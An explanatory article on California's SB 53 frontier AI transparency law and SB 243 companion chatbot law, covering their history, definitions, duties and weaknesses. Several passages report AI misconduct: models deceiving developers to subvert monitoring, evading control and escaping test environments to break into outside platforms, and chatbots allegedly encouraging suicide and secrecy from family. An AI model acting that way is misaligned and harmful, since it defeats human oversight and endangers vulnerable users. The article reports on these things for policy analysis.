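# California's SB 53 and SB 243: The Frontier AI Transparency Law and the Companion Chatbot Law of 2025

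## What are the two laws, and how did both come to be signed in autumn 2025?

In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on artificial intelligence, fourteen days apart.

On 29 September he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report certain dangerous incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage.

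On 13 October he signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. These are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and take measures to prevent sexual content in chats with users they know are minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

Legislators wrote SB 243 in response to deaths that families had already described in court. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes that mostly have not happened. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

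### How a bill becomes law in California

The California Legislature has two chambers, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. The legislator who introduces a bill is its author. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that asks for the bill and helps to write and promote it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) calls SB 243 "author-sponsored", meaning that Senator Steve Padilla brought it himself, without an outside sponsor.

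Committees in the first chamber examine a bill's substance and cost, and then the whole chamber votes. The second chamber repeats the process and can amend the bill, sometimes drastically. If it does, the bill returns to the first chamber for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or reject the amended version. After that, the governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

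The governor also has a deadline for signing bills, which in 2024 fell on 30 September, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In 2025 Newsom had 30 days from the end of the Legislature's work on 13 September, so he signed SB 243 on the last possible day. Little can be inferred from the order in which he signed the two bills, which reached his desk a day apart, SB 243 on 22 September and SB 53 on 23 September.

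### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 grew out of the defeat of SB 1047, a much stricter bill on the same subject that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate then approved the amended bill by 30 to 9.

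SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down. It would also have had to assess the finished model for critical harms, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these requirements. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

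Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered models based on their cost and computation, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He accepted Wiener's premise, though, writing that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

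In the message, Newsom also spoke warmly of bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes and threats to online privacy, and noted that he had just signed over a dozen laws on "specific, known risks". The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) put the number at 17 in 30 days. So in 2024 Newsom signed laws on present harms but vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk. The one partial exception was SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto. It required the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Cal OES now receives incident reports under SB 53.

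Instead of signing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to help California develop workable guardrails. Fortune (2024) described Li as a vocal opponent of SB 1047 who had written that it would harm American innovation. A supporter of the bill could reasonably have expected the group to oppose similar legislation.

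*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in its final form on 17 June 2025, endorses no particular bill but sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify". Its reasoning is that AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models, so policy should draw on that knowledge while giving outsiders ways to check it. The report recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harmful events after a model is in use. One of its historical cases is the tobacco industry, where companies suppressed research on their products and the public suffered as a result.

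In the part most relevant to SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy need not wait for observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Drawing on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they separate harms with clear evidence, such as scams, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations, from harms with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Experts disagree about whether the latter are months or decades away. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour policies that generate evidence. This modest position gives a legislator a reason to demand disclosure now without deciding which experts are right about catastrophic risks.

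The report also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had said that its Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. The companies disclosed these facts in their own documents, which no California law then required them to publish.

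Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. He said he was "closely monitoring" the experts' work (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The early bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Three weeks after the report came out, Wiener rewrote the bill. His 9 July announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, lists the additions: the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, at that stage to the Attorney General. Wiener presented this as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily. The timing was good because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision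 that would have blocked state AI regulation.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a dated record of the bill's progress, shows that the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May. The rewrite that added the bill's main duties came six weeks later, so the unanimous vote is almost no evidence of support for regulating frontier AI. The relevant votes came in September, after the bill had been narrowed further. The Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 and the Senate concurred by 29 to 8, which were still comfortable margins.

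Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" and said it filled a gap left by federal inaction. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were a little more careful, saying it "moves us towards" their principles. Their caution fits the text, because legislators had already removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have provided much of the verification in "trust but verify".

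Newsom signed SB 53 even though it shares features he had objected to when he vetoed SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computation, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and leaves out the smaller, specialised models that he had worried about. Its duties also apply whether or not a model works in a high-risk setting. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. But SB 53 places a much lighter burden on companies. It has no Board of Frontier Models and no ban on releasing a dangerous model, and its largest civil penalty is $1 million. The expert report gave Newsom the empirical basis he had asked for, which probably mattered, but the lighter duties seem to explain his decision better.

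### Where SB 243 came from

Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. A child's death prompted the bill, which had no expert panel behind it.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of growing attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that it had drawn her son in with addictive design and inappropriate sexual content. Padilla referred to the case when he announced the bill, and California Globe quotes him as saying that "our children are not lab rats for tech companies". He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the death had made it clear the technology was dangerous to children.

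Garcia became the bill's most visible advocate. She testified at several hearings and appeared with Padilla at a press conference in Sacramento on 8 July 2025. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025) reports that she said there that the chatbot never referred her son to a crisis line and never told him it was not human. Both complaints match duties that were in the bill from an early stage: a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot is artificial.

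The staff analyses of the two bills show how differently legislators could argue for them. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in April that concern about companion chatbots was "not just hypothetical", and cited the Setzer case and a lawsuit over a 17-year-old in Texas who had begun to harm himself. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 called some of the risks behind that bill "more speculative" and had to explain why a legislature might act on them anyway. A lawsuit gives only one side's account, and no court had established that a chatbot caused Setzer's death. But when legislators are trying to pass a bill, a grieving parent's testimony needs much less explanation than a threshold for biological risk.

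Two further events came too late to have caused SB 243, which was already well advanced. In mid-August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The report caused an outcry, but its effect on SB 243 is uncertain.

The other event was the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California. He died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the case became public in August when his parents sued OpenAI. According to the court filings, he had repeatedly told the chatbot that he meant to kill himself, and it had encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family. On 27 August Senator Steve Padilla (2025) wrote to every member of the Legislature about the case, quoting OpenAI's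 admission that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

The Florida death had been the reason for a bill on companion chatbots. In the letter, Padilla argued that the Raine case in California showed why SB 243's definition had to keep covering general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as a companion. Industry groups wanted such products excluded.

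LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) lists votes of 28 to 5 in the Senate in June, 59 to 1 in the Assembly on 10 September, and 33 to 3 when the Senate concurred the next day. Senate opposition shrank after amendments softened the bill, whereas SB 53 had gained opponents as it grew. Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards* notes that on the day of SB 243's final passage, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced an inquiry into seven companies over chatbots and children. The Legislature also passed AB 1064 that day, a stricter bill on children's chatbots that Newsom later vetoed.

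### The question the pairing raises

Newsom signed SB 243 as part of a package on children's safety online. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists 16 bills in the package, including SB 53, which it marks as previously signed. The governor's office thus presented a law about weapons and runaway AI systems alongside a law about teenagers and chatbots.

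The two bills' histories show much less contact than that list suggests. Wiener introduced SB 1047 months before Garcia's lawsuit made her son's death widely known, and Padilla's bill did not draw on the expert report. But the same Assembly committee handled both bills in July 2025, and the same legislators voted on them within days of each other in September. Anger over the chatbot deaths may have made those legislators readier to regulate AI in general. It may also have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk, or given a governor wary of the industry's objections an easier way to show that he was acting. The separate histories are some evidence that rules on present harm and rules on catastrophic risk neither helped nor competed with each other, but not strong evidence, because bills can affect each other late, during amendment and when the governor decides whether to sign them.

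## What does SB 53 require of AI developers?

SB 53 requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow the practices they describe. It does not set a safety level that models must reach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed, is 16 pages long, and much of its effect depends on its definitions.

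### Which companies have duties

SB 53 deals with foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed to produce a wide range of outputs and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

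Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner.

Four invented firms show how the two thresholds combine.

| Invented firm | Training | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Duties |
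|---|---|---|---|
| Alder sells a tutoring app that runs on another company's model | None | $3 billion | None |
| Birch trains its own model | 6 × 10^25 operations | $20 billion | None |
| Cedar is a startup partway through its first big training run | 2 × 10^26 operations planned | $80 million | Light |
| Dogwood is a startup like Cedar, but a retail chain owns it | 2 × 10^26 operations planned | $40 billion | Full |

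Alder and Birch have no duties under the law because it does not apply to a company based on revenue alone. If Birch spent another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for the same model, it would cross the computing threshold and immediately have the full duties. Alder could probably fine-tune the model it rents without becoming a frontier developer, since the definition is based on the computing that a firm itself has used or intends to use.

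Cedar must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and respect the rights of whistleblowers. Dogwood must do all of this and also publish a frontier AI framework, summarise its risk assessments and run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so Cedar does not face them.

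*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that when Newsom signed the law, outside analysts put only a few models above its computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. The paper also notes that the threshold did not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which US government testers had found far easier to hijack than comparable American models. That is a real gap, although an easily hijacked model can cause a catastrophe only if it is also capable enough. The more serious worry is that better training methods will produce dangerous capabilities with less computing.

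SB 53's findings state that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. The Legislature thus acknowledged Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold but did not resolve it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

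- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet both the numerical test and the conduct test. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the two tests as alternatives. On that reading, the law would cover any model that escaped its user's control, even if nobody could be hurt.

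The condition about human oversight also excludes cyberattacks that people closely supervise. If hackers directed a frontier model step by step to disable a power grid and 200 people died, the attack would not fit the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. The supervision would make no difference if the hackers used the model to design a pathogen instead.

The law excludes three other kinds of risk: risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage toward the $1 billion test.

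These definitions leave out a death like Sewell Setzer's. A chatbot that deepens a teenager's despair is not helping to build a weapon or launching a cyberattack. A lawyer might argue that its behaviour was an unsupervised crime or an escape from its developer's control, but one death would still be far below the threshold of more than 50. Even 60 such deaths would probably not qualify, because deaths that follow separate conversations over several months are hard to describe as a single incident. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without considering whether its chatbot is safe for children.

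### The frontier AI framework

The main duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
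3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training, from theft or tampering;
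8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the law does not specify what that approach must be. For example, the company must discuss third-party assessment, but the law does not require it to hire an assessor or follow the assessor's advice. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that the law leaves standards and methods to the company but then holds the company to them.

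The Legislature found that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The main change in SB 53 is that developers must comply with their frameworks. A company that skips a safety test it promised to run can now be violating state law, whereas before 2026 it might have faced only embarrassment.

This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to delay any model until an outside laboratory has tested it for help with biological weapons takes on a legal risk, while one that promises to "consider appropriate external input" takes on almost none. Publication offers some protection, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare frameworks and complain about vague ones. But the law has no rule on how specific a promise must be.

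Companies can also change their promises. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a company deleted its promise of outside testing on 1 March and released an untested model on 10 March, it would have until 31 March to publish the new framework and justification, so the public might not learn of the change until the model was already in use. The text appears to allow this, although the report accompanying the model's release would have to summarise how the company had followed its framework, and a misleading account would be a separate violation.

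### Transparency reports and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

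Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model. A company that writes thorough system cards may have little extra work to do.

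Under SB 53, releasing a model means letting an outside party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. Using it inside the company does not count either, so a developer could rely on a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they give Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model long before the public does. But the summary covers the company's own assessment, and SB 53 gives Cal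 OES no power to examine the model itself.

Under SB 53, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

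Companies may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade secret exception could be broad, since companies regard many details of training and testing as commercially valuable. Readers of the published documents cannot check whether a redaction was necessary.

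### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
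4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The ordinary report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

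Singer and Phillips-Robins rightly call this a high bar. Only deception by a model is reportable before anyone is hurt. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES until it led to death, injury, or a catastrophe. That seems a poor rule for a law meant to give early warning, because a warning would be most useful between the theft and its consequences.

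The same problem arises when models break into other organisations' computers. Such intrusions had already happened by November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An intrusion that injures nobody is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A model that broke in openly and left its developer a full record would probably not meet that test.

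Two of the categories, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control, do not refer to catastrophic risk, so a single death could be enough for either. Only loss of control could plausibly fit a death linked to a chatbot, and SB 53 does not define the term. It most naturally describes a system that its developer can no longer direct or stop, and a company can stop a chatbot by switching off the user's account. A family's lawyer might still argue that a developer had lost control of a chatbot if it encouraged a suicide despite its safety training.

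SB 53 also doesn't specify what investigation should follow an incident report or what evidence developers must keep. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) notes that state laws of this kind share this gap. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the redacted parts of published documents, not the logs that would show what a model did during an incident, so a developer could report an incident on time and still lack the records to explain it.

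### Whistleblowers

A company's staff are likely to be the first to know if it ignores its own framework. SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a scientist who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, but not an accountant who happens to see the test results. It is unclear whether it includes a researcher who trains models but has no formal safety role. The Future of Privacy Forum includes contractors among those protected, but the definition mentions only employees.

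Covered employees may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules. They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES.

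A frontier developer may not use a contract or company policy to prevent these disclosures, and may not retaliate against an employee who makes one. It must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. Large frontier developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates. The company's officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where the report accuses one of them.

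An employee who sues, claiming the company dismissed them for speaking up, must show that retaliation more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a more demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Employees who win can also recover their lawyers' fees.

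*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong for safety testers, who have substantial protection, but the criticism is stronger for everyone else at the company. California's general whistleblower law protects those employees if they report a violation of SB 53. However, that law covers reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53 makes very little dangerous conduct illegal. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a grave risk that breaks no rule has much less protection.

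The whistleblower chapter also defines a critical safety incident more widely than the main part of the law. In the main part, unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the whistleblower chapter, damage to or loss of property is enough, and the definition covers foundation models, not just frontier models. Since covered employees are those who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, the wider definition protects more people, such as a security engineer at a frontier developer whose job is to prevent costly thefts of a smaller model's weights. It does not widen what the company must report to Cal OES, so this engineer could be protected as a whistleblower while working on risks that the company never has to report.

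### What the state has to do

SB 53 also gives state agencies duties, most of which begin on 1 January 2027. From that date, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, Cal OES may find it difficult to say anything useful about them without identifying the company.

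The California Department of Technology must assess each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the technology. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on computing power has these advantages, since a developer can estimate computing power before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities may only become clear afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the department can only recommend changes. The Legislature would have to adopt them, so an outdated threshold could survive for years if legislators were busy or divided.

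The law also keeps CalCompute, the public computing cluster from Wiener's early bill, but only at the planning stage. It establishes a consortium of 14 unpaid members from universities and national laboratories, labour organisations, public interest groups and the technology field. They are to design a cloud computing service, preferably housed within the University of California, that would widen access to computing and support research that benefits the public. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must cover costs, possible funding, governance and who could use the cluster. The provision takes effect only if the state budget or another measure funds it, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered the report.

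SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. For example, San Francisco, where several AI companies have their headquarters, could not require its own safety framework. The override would not prevent a city from making rules about chatbots and children. For incident reporting, the law lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard.

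### Disclosure as a source of evidence

None of these duties sets a safety standard for models. A large frontier developer could conclude that its new model carries a serious catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model the same day. It would violate SB 53 only if its own framework prohibited the release or its statements were misleading. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as having established "baseline requirements" for deploying safe AI. That overstates the law, which requires companies to disclose information but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

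A serious argument for SB 53 is that it could ease what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, but waiting for certainty may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence through the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to Newsom. Companies design the safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check what they say. Legislators can later use that evidence to write stricter or better-targeted rules.

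The theory explains several features of the law that otherwise look timid. If nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether a model can help make a weapon, it is reasonable to let companies try different tests and publish what they find. A detailed state test written in 2025 might have been obsolete by the time the law took effect. The law also requires the state to revisit its thresholds every year and aggregate incident reports, which makes sense if it is supposed to lead to another law.

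SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It does not require an independent audit, and the state's main sources are companies' own summaries and incident reports and whatever whistleblowers choose to disclose. The high threshold for reporting incidents is a particular weakness by the theory's own standards, because it excludes most near misses, which are useful evidence. Ziosi and the co-authors accept part of this criticism, writing that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their favourable view of the basic design deserves some caution, since Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 expert report and another co-author, Cuéllar, helped to lead that project and has since joined Anthropic.

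California has started to build on SB 53. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that set criteria for independent AI verification bodies and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). In November his administration published recommendations that go much further. Under these, the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards. It would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and collect reports on more kinds of incident, and it could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. SB 53 itself contains none of these powers.

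SB 53's effect on this is harder to determine. Outsiders could not tell whether the law had supplied new evidence, because incident reports to Cal OES are confidential and the agency's first annual summary was not yet due. Victims can also discover intrusions into outside platforms, or the companies can choose to disclose them, and either could have happened without SB 53.

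## What does SB 243 require of chatbot operators?

SB 243 applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Unlike SB 53, the final text (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a two-person startup has the same duties as Google.

The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* explains that the duties fall on the company offering the chatbot, even if another firm supplies most of the technology. Alder, the invented tutoring company, has no duties under SB 53 because it rents its model, but it would have duties under SB 243 if its tutor counted as a companion chatbot.

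### What counts as a companion chatbot

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that users talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

It is unclear whether those last two features are requirements or only examples. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations is probably not covered if they are requirements, but it could be if they are examples, because it can still comfort a lonely user within a single conversation. The word "including" suggests they are examples, though an operator could argue that the "and" between them means both are required. The law does not define "social needs".

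Three kinds of product are exempt:

- a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- a video game character that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics;
- a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, does not sustain a relationship across interactions and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

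The exemption for business bots depends heavily on the word "only". *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* (VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, 2025) gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that books rooms but also remembers returning guests, asks about their last stay and tries to keep them chatting. Its main purpose is customer service, but it may no longer be used only for that. The article raises the same doubt about shopping assistants and about "study buddy" bots that encourage students, so Alder may not be exempt.

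The other two exemptions are also narrow. A video game character is exempt only if it can't discuss topics outside the game, such as a player's divorce. A speaker that sets timers and plays music is exempt, but one that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them the next morning probably isn't.

### Whether general assistants are covered

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably fall within the definition of a companion chatbot, at least in their ordinary consumer versions. The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) stresses that the definition depends on what a system can do. SB 243 covers a chatbot that can meet social needs even if its maker designed it for writing emails, whereas the European Union's AI Act often depends on a system's intended purpose. The productivity exemption does not help the operators of these assistants much,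 since people use them for more than productivity.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis written for the Assembly's vote. It contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products like Replika and Character.AI that companies explicitly market as companions. But it also reports a complaint from the trade group TechNet that the definition still included general-purpose models. TechNet asked whether a model that runs a mock job interview would be meeting a social need. Legislators had this objection before them when they passed the bill without excluding general assistants.

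The following spring, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were more direct. Their analysis of a later bill with the same definition, *Companion chatbots* (2026), states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots" because many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to act like a friend. A court would not have to follow a staff opinion written after SB 243 became law, but the Legislature kept the definition when it passed Adam's Law, its stricter law on children and chatbots, a few months later.

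The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) warns that makers of general-purpose products may continue to face uncertainty. It notes that California's definition is slightly broader than New York's because New York's companion law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, while California's does not.

The companies' behaviour fits the broad reading but doesn't prove it. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which covers its assistant Pi, cites California's companion chatbot chapter by name. Anthropic has published a protocol for Claude on "suicidal ideation, suicide, and self-harm", almost exactly the statute's phrase, but the document never mentions SB 243. These companies had other reasons to act, including the lawsuits over users' deaths.

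### What operators owe every user

Operators have three main duties that apply whatever a user's age.

An operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person talking to it would be misled into thinking it was human. A well-known product sold as an AI assistant may never need this notice, while a character with a human name, a photograph and a life story might. Because the test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, it may not protect the users most likely to be confused. The Assembly's analysis describes a Belgian father who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person before he died by suicide. SB 243 would not have required a notice for him if a reasonable person would have recognized that Eliza was artificial.

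The most important duty concerns suicide and self-harm. Operators may not let a chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol online. The duty also covers adults, which matters because some of the deaths that led to lawsuits were of adults. The Assembly committee lists a 23-year-old in Texas who died in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him.

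Under Anthropic's published protocol, automated systems detect when a user of its consumer app may be at risk, and the app then shows a banner with crisis services suited to the user's location. Claude is meant to stay supportive and keep encouraging the user to seek human help. Inflection's published protocol also refers users to local services, but its chatbot, Pi, may interrupt a conversation or pause it for a while. Both approaches seem to satisfy the statute, which does not specify whether a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal person. Neither protocol gives a figure for how often detection fails.

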